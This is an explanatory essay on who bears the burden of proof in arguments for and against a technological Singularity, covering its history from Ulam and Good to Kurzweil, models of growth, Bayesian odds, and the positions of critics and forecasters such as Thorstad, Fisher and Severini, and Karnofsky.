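# The burden of proof in arguments for and against a technological Singularity

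## What a technological Singularity is, and what a burden of proof is

A technological Singularity is a future period in which technical progress becomes so fast that it radically transforms human affairs. Some people expect one within decades, usually because of artificial intelligence (AI). Others think the idea is closer to religion than to science. Much of their disagreement is about which side has to argue for its position. Believers tend to think that past growth, or the state of computing, already makes a Singularity the default expectation, so anyone who doubts it should explain what would prevent it. Doubters tend to think that such a large claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that they have nothing to refute until someone provides it.

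### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, although later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 article in Fortune about technology in general, von Neumann had written of an "accelerating industrial revolution" that was running out of geographical and political room.

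The British statistician Good (1966) brought thinking machines into the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

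*The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium by the mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), gave the name its modern sense. Vinge expected technology to create minds greater than human ones, whether in computers, in large networks, through close links between people and machines, or by improving the brain biologically. Vinge said it would be surprising if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge also noted a difference between the two older ideas. Vinge read von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress, but considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, Vinge argued, the world would get only a glut of riches that it never properly absorbed.

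The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a coming period of technological change so rapid and deep that it will alter human life irreversibly. Kurzweil bases this forecast on exponential improvement in technology, and he expects people to merge with their machines.

### Two claims under one name

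Ulam described technology as a whole speeding up, while Good described a machine that builds a better machine. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) argues that these are separate theses, and that calling a general economic or technological speed-up a "Singularity" has blurred them. His example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which computers can run software copies of scanned human brains. Anyone who owns a computer can then turn it into a skilled worker, and Hanson's equations give a world economy that doubles in months. But no mind in the model is smarter than the smartest living person, so the speed-up happens without an intelligence explosion.

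An intelligence explosion is one route to a Singularity, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. It is driven by recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system's gains in ability increase its capacity to make further gains. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that better software alone could drive, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs faster chip production as well.

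In an earlier post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group in Berkeley, Yudkowsky divided views of the Singularity into three schools, each with a modest version and a strong one. Kurzweil's school holds that technological change speeds up further technological change, and its strong version adds that the curves of progress are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive. Vinge's school holds that minds better than ours will make the future very strange, and its strong version adds that nobody can predict anything about that future. The school of Good and Yudkowsky holds that intelligence can be used to increase intelligence, and its strong version adds that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, so that improvements multiply.

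The modest versions support each other, but the strong ones contradict each other. Someone who extends today's rate of improvement in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, contradicts Vinge's strong claim by predicting at all, and contradicts the runaway by predicting a steady pace. If the curve stayed smooth after machines had overtaken people, that would be evidence for one school and against another, even though members of both are called believers in the Singularity.

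After several years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject, Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* that all careful accounts of a Singularity in this century have three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computations per dollar, economic output or intelligence itself. Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, whether it takes hours or decades. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Superintelligence means minds so far above the human range that an IQ score would be uninformative. These might be machines or technologically enhanced people, and Eden complains that writers who mix up the two have caused endless confusion.

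Because the definition joins three components, a critic can accept some and reject the rest. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but sees no discontinuity. Chaisson argues that, on a cosmic scale, the step to superintelligence need not be more important than earlier steps in the growth of complex systems.

The definition does not quite fit everything that people call a Singularity. Hanson's economy of copied brains accelerates enormously without any superintelligence, unless a large number of copies counts as one. Ulam does not mention superior minds in his sentence either. A proof that superintelligence is impossible would therefore rule out the Singularity in Eden's and Vinge's senses, but it would not refute the broader claim about the pace of change.

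### Four kinds of growth

"Acceleration" is a loose word, and much of the argument depends on which kind of growth a writer means. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its percentage rate and doubling time stay constant. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3% a year doubles in about 23.

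Hyperbolic growth is faster than any exponential. Its percentage growth rate rises with the size of the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, tracing an S-curve.

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) uses a calculation from earlier writers to show how hyperbolic growth might arise. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years, and that the researchers who make them faster are programs running on those computers. After the first doubling the researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. The table compares this series with the three other kinds of growth,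 with the figures chosen so that every quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 in the second year.

| Growth | Rule | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | adds 0.5 a year | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3 | 5 |
| Exponential | doubles every 2 years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 16 |
| Hyperbolic | each doubling takes half as long as the last | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | no value |
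| Logistic | levels off at 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Someone with only the figures for years 0 and 2 could not tell the rows apart. The exponential and logistic rows are still close in year 4, but by year 8 the exponential figure is more than twice the logistic one. Kevin Kenny, commenting under Felten's post, pointed out that a great many natural processes look exponential but are logistic, and that it is almost impossible to tell from the early part of the curve where it will bend.

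The doubling time in the exponential row never changes, so there is no date at which growth turns into something else. An exponential trend on its own has Eden's acceleration but not the discontinuity. To argue for a turning point, a writer has to add that the quantity will cross some important threshold, such as the ability of a human researcher.

The hyperbolic row does contain such a date, but hardly anybody believes that growth will actually become infinite. Felten knows of no theoretical reason to expect it. Hutter, who defines a singularity as infinite change in finite time, thinks the laws of physics will probably forbid one, and accepts a vast but finite transformation as a reasonable approximation. Kurzweil also writes that growth rates will stay finite. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Felten, granted that growth must eventually slow and asked whether it might first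 reach 10% a year, or 100%. He thought most people would call a large enough increase a singularity. Proving that nothing grows to infinity would therefore refute the hyperbolic formula, but it would contradict very few of the people who use the word "singularity".

### Three senses of a burden of proof

Court rules determine which party must prove its case and how thoroughly. Arguments about the future have no such rules, and people who say "the burden of proof is on the other side" may mean any of three things.

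The evidential burden is how strong the evidence must be to make a claim credible, given how probable the claim was beforehand. Good was an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, which makes this precise. One starts with a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. No evidence can raise a starting probability of zero, which is why, according to Gizmodo, Good assigned a small positive probability even to the existence of God, in which he did not believe.

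The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99: one chance for the claim against ninety-nine chances against it. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

A claim with odds of 1 to 99 needs a ratio in brackets of 99 to reach even odds, which means the evidence must be 99 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim that starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a ratio of only 9. So two people can agree completely about the strength of the same evidence and still reach different conclusions. If the evidence has a ratio of 10, a person who started at 10% moves to about 53%, while a person who started at 1% moves to about 9%.

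The strength of evidence depends on the ratio between how likely it is if a Singularity is coming and how likely it is if not, and even impressive facts can have a low ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steady improvement in computers is 90% likely if a Singularity is coming and 60% likely if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, which raises the probability of a claim from 1% to about 1.5%. Several pieces of evidence can raise it much more, because the ratios of independent findings multiply, so two findings with a ratio of 10 each give a combined ratio of 100. Two charts drawn from the same data are not independent, so their ratios cannot be multiplied this way.

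This burden attaches to a claim, regardless of who makes it. If someone initially gives a Singularity a 90% chance, the claim that it won't happen starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach even odds. The arithmetic doesn't determine which starting probability is reasonable.

The dialectical burden is the duty to give reasons for what one asserts in an argument. It depends on what each person has said, so it can shift during a conversation. When Vinge writes that the Singularity will happen if it can happen at all, he should give the reader an argument. When Felten says that he knows of no basis for expecting a literal singularity, he is only declining to be convinced and has much less to justify. But Felten went on to assert that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows faster than exponentially. This is a claim about the world, so he then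 had to defend it. Christiano offered the long-run history of human population and output as a counter-example to it.

The practical burden of proof is how probable a danger or a benefit must be before it justifies action, and it depends on what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $1,000. If it is certain to work, it is worth its cost once the danger is more probable than 1 in 1,000. If it works half the time, the danger must be more probable than 1 in 500. Someone may therefore think a Singularity quite unlikely and still want governments to prepare for one. Eden reasons this way when he warns that, if there is any truth in the concerns about AI, society cannot do without a policy.

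A low practical threshold does not by itself favour caution. Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Vinge lists human extinction among the possible results of building one. Enormous stakes can therefore be a reason either to build the machine or to avoid building it. A claim can also be worth acting on without being credible, so an argument that meets the practical burden does not necessarily meet the evidential one.

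### Trend and prospect

Who bears these burdens depends on which argument for a Singularity is being made. The trend argument is that the long-run acceleration of knowledge or output will continue and so lead to a Singularity, whatever the technology. The prospect argument is that a particular development in AI, especially machines that improve themselves, will produce one.

An objection to a prospect argument can leave a trend argument unaffected, and vice versa. If a critic shows that a promising line of AI research has reached a dead end, that weakens a prospect argument that relied on it, but a defender of the trend can reply that growth has continued despite many dead ends and that something else will sustain it. If the critic instead shows that world growth stopped accelerating decades ago, that undermines the trend argument but not Good's reasoning about machines that design machines,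 which never used the history of growth as a premise.

Many writers argue from both prospects and trends. Vinge treats superhuman minds, a prospect, as the essence of the Singularity, but bases the forecast of its date largely on a trend, the steady improvement of computer hardware. Vinge also wrote that if the forecast were wrong, hardware improvement would begin to level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing the next machine. Few advocates have told critics so plainly what evidence would count against their forecasts. When an advocate has not, the critic has to work out whether it is enough to rebut the particular prospects in AI or whether they must show that the long-run trend will fail.

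## What a critic has to show

The trend argument and the prospect argument share a conclusion but no premises, so a critic has to know which of them to answer. The trend argument needs three premises:

1. Over the long run, the growth of knowledge, technology or output has accelerated.
2. Whatever causes the acceleration does not depend on any one technology, and it will keep working.
3. If the acceleration continues, technical progress will become fast enough to transform human affairs radically.

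The prospect argument needs four:

1. People will build an AI system that does AI research about as well as human researchers do.
2. That system will design a better one, which will design a better one still.
3. The improvements will not become too small, too slow or too expensive before AI is far beyond human ability.
4. AI that far beyond human ability will speed up technical progress enough to transform human affairs radically.

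Advocates seldom write their premises out like this, but most criticisms are aimed at one of them.

| Criticism | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Inventions changed life more in our grandparents' time than in ours | Growth has accelerated |
| Growth curves level off | The acceleration will keep going |
| An economy can grow quickly without changing how people live | Continued acceleration would transform human affairs |
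| Only living brains can be intelligent | People will build an AI researcher |
| A machine that learns from people can only copy them | The AI researcher will design a better one |
| Each improvement is harder to find than the last | The improvements will go far enough |
| Drug trials and elections take time, however clever the machines are | AI far beyond human ability would transform human affairs |

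In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) argues against the idea that progress is accelerating by comparing his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power. Nordmann, born in 1956, saw mainly the spread of computers. A reader called TomC replied with a very long list of changes since about 1957, from cargo containers to magnetic resonance imaging. Neither Nordmann's comparison nor TomC's list can show whether progress has accelerated, because neither has a unit of measurement.

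*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the economist Daron Acemoglu, who made the criticism about copying in 2024. That criticism looks weaker now. The computer scientist Conitzer reports in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that AI systems already come up with new research ideas, including one he saw himself in economic theory. He adds that this doesn't show that they can have radically new ideas that people could not have had.

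### Why one dead end is not enough

The trend argument does not depend on a particular technology, so the failure of any one method of building AI does not refute it. Vinge took this position as early as 1983. According to Fisher and Severini, he was more certain that the Singularity would come than about how, and he called the process "not important". Kurzweil expects every technology to level off eventually and a new one to take over each time, so a dead end is consistent with the pattern he describes.

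Even a long-standing trend will end if every possible route to a Singularity is closed. A critic might therefore try to rule out the routes one by one, but this is harder than it looks.

*Singularity Objections*, a list of objections and replies that McCabe (2008) posted to the SL4 mailing list, names several routes to a Singularity. Engineers might scan a human brain and simulate it, or borrow its algorithms for ordinary computers. They might evolve a mind by simulating natural selection, or build one from cognitive science and established AI techniques. Or brain research might make the researchers themselves more intelligent. Suppose a critic gives each of these five routes only a 5% chance, and that the routes are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. To be 95% sure that none will succeed,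 the critic has to put each route's chance at about 1%.

The critic also has to think of every route to a Singularity. Someone who refuted everything on McCabe's list in 2008 would still have missed language models, which aren't on it. These models learn from huge amounts of text and are now a major reason people take self-improvement seriously.

The 23% assumes that the routes are independent, but McCabe's are not. Simulated brains and simulated evolution, for example, both need enormous computing power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all five routes need a condition that has a 20% chance of being met, and that each route has a 25% chance of working if it is met. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to about 15%, and adding more routes can't raise it above 20%. A critic who wants to deny a Singularity would therefore do better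 to look for something that all the routes need than to attack them separately. The third premise of the prospect argument is an obvious candidate, since every kind of self-improving AI would stall if improvements became too hard to find.

### Denying and withholding belief

A critic who only withholds belief can ignore this arithmetic. If an advocate offers an argument, the critic need only point to a premise that lacks good support. The critic doesn't have to survey the other routes, because nobody has yet given a reason to believe in them.

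In practice people move between the two positions without noticing. In *No nonsense*, the mathematician Haggstrom (2013) replied to a guest post by David Sumpter, another mathematician, who had called arguments for an intelligence explosion nonsense. As Haggstrom read him, Sumpter thought that an explosion must be very improbable because it is so much harder to achieve than a robot that can walk for two minutes in a light wind. Haggstrom, who was agnostic about the explosion, argued that a much harder task need not be much less likely to succeed. His example was a half marathon, which is 42 times as long as its first 500 metres. He put his chance of running the first 500 metres at 99.5% and his chance of finishing the race at 97%.

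Sumpter then explained that he had not meant to call an intelligence explosion unlikely. He didn't know whether it would happen, and he thought nobody had the data to build a model that could give it a probability. Haggstrom's half marathon example doesn't answer that, because he could predict his own race from having finished it 16 times out of 16, and nobody has such a record for intelligence explosions. To answer this second position, an advocate has to produce and defend a model.

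A critic who withholds belief may be tempted to treat an unproven claim as a refuted one. Haggstrom warned a commenter called Emil that there is a huge jump from saying that something "has not been established" to saying that there is no reason to take it seriously. Emil asked why physical limits should stop AI only after it had become superintelligent. Haggstrom replied that this was an open problem. That seems right, and it leaves the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know where the limits are, whether high or low.

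Advocates can also lighten their burden of proof by claiming less. *Rebooting the singularity*, an academic defence of the hypothesis, concludes only that it "continues to demand serious attention". To reject that conclusion, a critic has to show much more than that a Singularity is unproven.

### Asking for proof that growth will slow

Some people who expect technological progress to keep accelerating think the critic should bear the burden of proof. They argue that progress has accelerated throughout history and see no reason for that to change. They add that a theory without a slowdown is simpler than one with it.

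A theory with a slowdown in it may fit the past as well as one without. Suppose engineers know that chips have improved because their parts have shrunk, and that the parts cannot become smaller than atoms. One theory is that improvement will stop at that limit. Another is that undiscovered physics will carry it further. Both predict the same history up to now, so the ratio between the probabilities of the evidence under the two theories is 1, and the history favours neither. Anyone who expects the undiscovered physics needs some other reason for it.

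This reply works best when somebody knows what has driven a trend and where it must end. Nobody knows that clearly for knowledge or output as a whole, and a long record does give some reason to expect a trend to continue for a while. But steady growth is no safer than acceleration as a permanent forecast. In the Cold Takes post *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky points out that even today's growth of a few percent a year cannot last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms. In another Cold Takes post, *A note on historical economic growth*, he rejects the idea that a pattern of constant growth puts "a very high burden of proof" on anyone who predicts transformative AI this century.

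Critics also object to being asked for proof that nobody could give. The speed at which a single processor works through a sequence of steps stopped rising quickly some years ago, which might be expected to count against a Singularity. An advocate can answer that the slowdown counts only if a deep physical limit prevents a recovery. But nobody can prove that speeds will never rise again, so if the advocate insists on such proof, no observation could ever count against a Singularity.

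The complaint is justified against anyone who does insist on proof. An observation can also make a claim less probable without disproving it. In an online discussion, *Can AI going FOOM be "surprised" and revised* ("FOOM" is slang for sudden, runaway self-improvement), one participant says it would be evidence against a Singularity if someone built an AI system at or slightly above the human level and it did not go on to improve itself enough to change the world drastically. This is a reasonable test for the prospect argument, but nobody can run it until such a system exists. The other participant asks how long people should wait before turning to other problems.

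A critic can fairly ask believers for dates, because without them the passage of time cannot count against a prediction. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a Singularity by 2045, 20% to a later one, and 30% to none at all. If 2045 passes without one, the first possibility is ruled out, and the probabilities of the other two rise in proportion to 40% and 60%. The person's total probability of a Singularity has then fallen from 70% to 40% merely because time has passed.

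### From faster knowledge to better machines

Growth can accelerate without an intelligence explosion, as it does in Hanson's economy of copied brains. Knowledge can grow faster because there are more researchers, or because they communicate better. Output can grow faster for reasons that have little to do with invention. Nordmann attributes the steep rise since about 1750 to capitalism, and argues that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technical progress. To infer an intelligence explosion from accelerating growth, an advocate has to add the premises that people will learn to build machines that do AI research and that the machines' improvements will build on one another. Both premises belong to the prospect argument, and a graph of past growth can at most make them more plausible.

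Nordmann gives an example of how a graph can hide such a gap. In 2002, paralysed patients with implants could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute. Four years later they could send 40, enough for about five letters. The minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. But the patients were spelling out words by intense concentration, and Nordmann saw no reason why faster spelling should lead to transmitting thoughts directly. He objects to the inference, so his objection would stand even if researchers reached the speed of speech by some other method.

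Some proponents accept the point and do without the graphs. TomC, the reader with the long list, told Nordmann that a history of acceleration is "only supporting evidence, not a necessary condition". For him the question was whether people could gather enough processing power to produce a self-improving AI. McCabe likewise answers the objection that extrapolation proves nothing by describing ways to build AI, and says that the case does not depend on Kurzweil's predictions. But he still relies on extrapolation to answer the objection that a war or a shortage of resources might delay the Singularity, replying that exponential progress has continued for centuries and that even the Second World War did not slow it.

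Proponents who don't rely on trends at all no longer have to explain why a curve will continue. But they have to defend each step of the prospect argument with its own evidence, and they lose the easiest way to estimate when a Singularity would happen.

### *Making AI Inevitable*

Fisher and Severini argue that the people they call "transformationalists" bear a heavier burden of proof than "skeptics". Transformationalists think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, could arrive soon and would change society profoundly. Skeptics doubt that AI can meet these expectations.

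Transformationalists and skeptics can each be strong or weak. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil consider the change inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a weak transformationalist, thinks it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible. Weak skeptics accept long-range forecasting but prefer different models. The physicist Theodore Modis, for instance, fits S-curves to trends that Kurzweil considers exponential. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think that nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead, or that nearer problems should come first.

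The labels "weak skeptic" and "strong skeptic" can mislead readers about how much each critic has to prove. Modis counts as a weak skeptic, but he makes definite predictions that he has to defend. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini observe that the American figure is now about 92% and still rising. Boden counts as a strong skeptic, but she has much less to defend if she only declines to forecast. The philosopher John Searle also counts as a strong skeptic, for arguing that a non-biological intelligence is impossible, which is as bold a claim as any of Kurzweil's.

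According to Fisher and Severini, a transformationalist has to establish three things. First, non-biological intelligence must be possible, and people must be able to recognize it. Second, the process of history must stay much the same over very long periods, or the distant past is no guide to the future. Third, technology must continue to progress exponentially, which they say requires innovations to keep outpacing bottlenecks. Strong transformationalists have to be certain of all three, which Fisher and Severini think takes something closer to faith in technology than to science.

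The burden is heavy because the critic has to show that all three requirements are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. The calculation about routes worked the other way, since each additional route helped the advocate.

But the list includes more than either argument needs. Someone who expects AGI because of what present systems can do doesn't need the claim that history follows one pattern. And a machine can speed up research whether or not anyone agrees that it is truly intelligent. Fisher and Severini have in effect combined the premises of the trend argument with those of the prospect argument, so a person who relies on only one of these arguments doesn't have to defend every premise. Their case is much stronger against people who claim certainty, because serious doubt about any one necessary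 premise defeats that claim. They themselves say that the weaker form of the position is difficult but not impossible to defend.

### When the "if" drops out

A year before his article on the Singularity, Nordmann described a different way of escaping the burden of proof. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is about the ethics of human enhancement, but the pattern is the same. A sentence begins with "if" and a remote possibility, then gives a consequence that is presented as urgent. By the end, the possibility is treated as something that is on its way. One can reasonably say that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Nordmann objects when this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

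Nordmann argues that growth curves make the slide easier, because "if present trends continue" sounds almost like a guarantee. He contrasts this with global warming, where people first asked whether the trend was real and only then what to do about it. He also accuses Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and Nordmann took him to be treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. That reading seems too harsh. Bostrom is right that people who are sure there will be no such AI have to defend that claim, though this doesn't show that such AI is probable.

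Nordmann also complains that people squander scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. In *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008), the philosopher Rebecca Roache replies that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. Both can be right. People should not treat a hypothetical scenario as fact, but they can still estimate how likely it is and decide how much attention it deserves.

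### Acting before the question is settled

Whether governments and companies should wait for the argument to be settled before acting depends partly on whether a precaution would still work later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly managed intelligence explosion would cause a loss of 1,000, and that a precaution causes a loss of 10 and works half the time. If the precaution would work equally well after the question was settled, it is better to wait, because people would then accept the loss of 10 only if the danger was real. But if it would work only one time in twenty by then, acting now is better if the probability of the danger is above about 2.2%. So a critic who wants proof before anyone acts has to argue that there will still be time to take an effective precaution once the proof exists.

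The decision to start recursive self-improvement is harder, since no developer makes it alone. Conitzer models it as a game between two developers. Each gains 1 by starting, and each start does an expected damage of *r* to both. A selfish developer will start if *r* is below 1, whatever the other does. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above one half. So when *r* is between one half and 1, two selfish developers will both start, though each would be better off if neither did. Suppose a catastrophe would harm each developer 100 times as much as starting would benefit it. A selfish developer would then accept a 1% risk of catastrophe from its own start, while the two together should accept no more than 0.5% from each.

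In another version of the game, the second start adds no danger, because the process either ends in disaster or does not, whoever begins it. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours with candles in a house that may be extremely flammable. If *r* is above 1, neither should light a candle while the other holds back. But a neighbour who is sure the other will light one may as well do the same, however great the risk. A developer who believes an intelligence explosion is inevitable is in the same position, so no evidence about the danger will give it a selfish reason to stop. Fisher and Severini have a similar fear. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

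Conitzer himself thinks nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe while people understand its risks so poorly. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. The long list ranged from repairing weaknesses in computer security to deeply understanding how to make advanced AI act for the good of humanity. He thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some may have pictured a much stronger version of today's AI, and others machines that build and run their own factories, or minds whose reasoning people could not follow at all. Better computer security might be well worthwhile against the first of these but do very little about the last.

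## How probable a Singularity is before detailed evidence

Many sceptics give a Singularity a very low starting probability because it would be so unlike anything that has happened before, and they therefore require strong evidence for it. Others have tried to estimate a fair starting probability from very little information about AI, and they think a Singularity, or something like it, is a serious possibility even on that basis.

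### When a claim is extraordinary

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) begins his case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He applies it to the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than the average person. He also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who imagines a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

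Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean implausible, and "implausible" to mean that the claim has a low probability before the evidence comes in. Under these definitions, the principle restates the rule about odds, so anyone who accepts the rule must also accept the principle. People can still dispute whether the claim starts with a low probability.

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis needs strong evidence because the growth it predicts would be so unusual. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20. In a model that Thorstad takes from Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Many quantities grow quickly for a time and then slow down, so an advocate has to explain why intelligence would not. Thorstad says that showing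 such growth is physically possible, or offering a few suggestive considerations, isn't enough. He thinks people should give the hypothesis a low probability until advocates produce many excellent reasons for it.

He doesn't say how low the starting probability is, and this makes a great difference. If it is 1 in 20, two independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 10 each would raise it well above 50%. If it is 1 in a million, six such findings would only raise it to about 50%.

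Thorstad also moves between withholding belief and denying the hypothesis. He says his reasons for doubt do not rule out a Singularity but put a burden on its advocates. Yet he writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", a claim he has to defend. The abstract of his November 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". Calling them "undersupported" is easier to justify because it only withholds belief.

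Whether the growth is unusual also depends on what it is compared with. A commenter under *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of the paper, argued that world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so it would not be extraordinary for the pattern to continue. The commenter granted that this would not by itself imply a Singularity in intelligence, but argued that if the economy did grow that way, a very large increase in machine intelligence would seem an ordinary part of it. This uses a trend argument to lower the burden of proof on a prospect argument, and it works only if the long-run pattern is real and has not ended.

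### Karnofsky on claims that seem "too wild"

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky says he first reacted much as Thorstad does, then changed his mind. He was at the time co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had commissioned several of the studies he relied on. He uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, in particular systems that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of developing such AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

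People often find a forecast of a Singularity too wild to believe even when they can't find a mistake in it. Karnofsky suggests that they are noticing a simple, relevant way to look at the claim that makes it very unlikely. If someone says that their new company will be the next Google, we think of the enormous number of companies that never came close. If someone says that universities will be obsolete in ten years, we think of how many centuries they have lasted. Each comparison gives a starting probability, and the person making the claim then has to explain what is different this time. The feeling therefore deserves an answer, but a critic who relies on it should be able to name the comparison behind it.

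Karnofsky considers several comparisons that might justify the feeling that claims about transformative AI carry a massive burden of proof. Two of them, with the history of economic growth and with the record of exaggerated predictions about AI, do not seem to him to create such a burden. He had been most troubled by the comparison between this century and all the others.

### The most important century

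In his series of essays, Karnofsky argues that if transformative AI arrives, there is at least a 50% chance that people will soon cease to be the main force in world events. If that happens, he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over will be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization that lasts for billions of years. If the chance that transformative AI arrives is two thirds, the chance of the first outcome is about 33% and the chance of both is about 17%. He therefore puts the chance that this is the "most important century" at 15% to 30%, depending on how the phrase is defined.

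Only one century can be the most important. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If their future is as long as their past, a randomly chosen century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and the chance falls below 1 in 10 million.

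Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random one. If our descendants have billions of years ahead of them, we live extremely close to the beginning, when people are more likely to determine what happens later. For most of human history there were few people and hardly any cumulative technical progress. Civilization began only about 10,000 years ago and has already produced computers and spacecraft. He therefore thinks it reasonable to expect somebody to launch a galaxy-wide civilization within the next 100,000 years, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 10,000. Spreading 100% evenly over 1,000 centuries, or 10% over 100 centuries, gives each century a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

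He concedes that this is still about 100 times lower than his own figures, so a burden of proof remains. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, whereas starting from 1 in 10 million would have taken a ratio of about 1.8 million. He gives further reasons to think this century is special, without putting numbers on them. For instance, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and people have been trying to build AI for less than a century.

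Most of the reduction depends on the assumption that people or their successors will probably spread across the galaxy. Someone who gives that only a 1% chance in the next 100,000 years would put this century's share at 1 in 100,000. They would disagree with Karnofsky about the distant future but might still agree with him about AI. One reader similarly argued in an online discussion of the essay that an AI revolution could be as big as the Industrial Revolution and still be followed by several others of the same size, so "transformative AI is coming this century" and "this is the most important century" are different claims. Karnofsky agreed and said the second was substantially less likely. A Singularity would not have to be the most important event in billions of years either, so the starting probability of 1 in 10 million does not apply to it.

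Karnofsky also distrusts this kind of argument in general. He says that somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and that it is dangerous to reason in a way that would reliably lead those people to deny it. That is true, but the same reasoning gives people in every other century the right answer. Whether it is a bad way to reason depends on how much harm the one mistake would do, which is a matter for the practical burden of proof.

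Another reader had published a list of reasons not to expect an explosion of growth, and thought Karnofsky had ignored the best of them. Karnofsky took the list to be mainly about economic trends. He said that if those trends were his only evidence, he would give a growth explosion this century perhaps a 5% to 10% chance, and that his higher estimate came mainly from studying AI itself. The reader replied that four of the list's six main points were about science and technology, including a decline in new scientific insights per person and a years-long slowdown in the improvement of computer hardware. The reader considered this fairly strong evidence against an explosion driven by computers.

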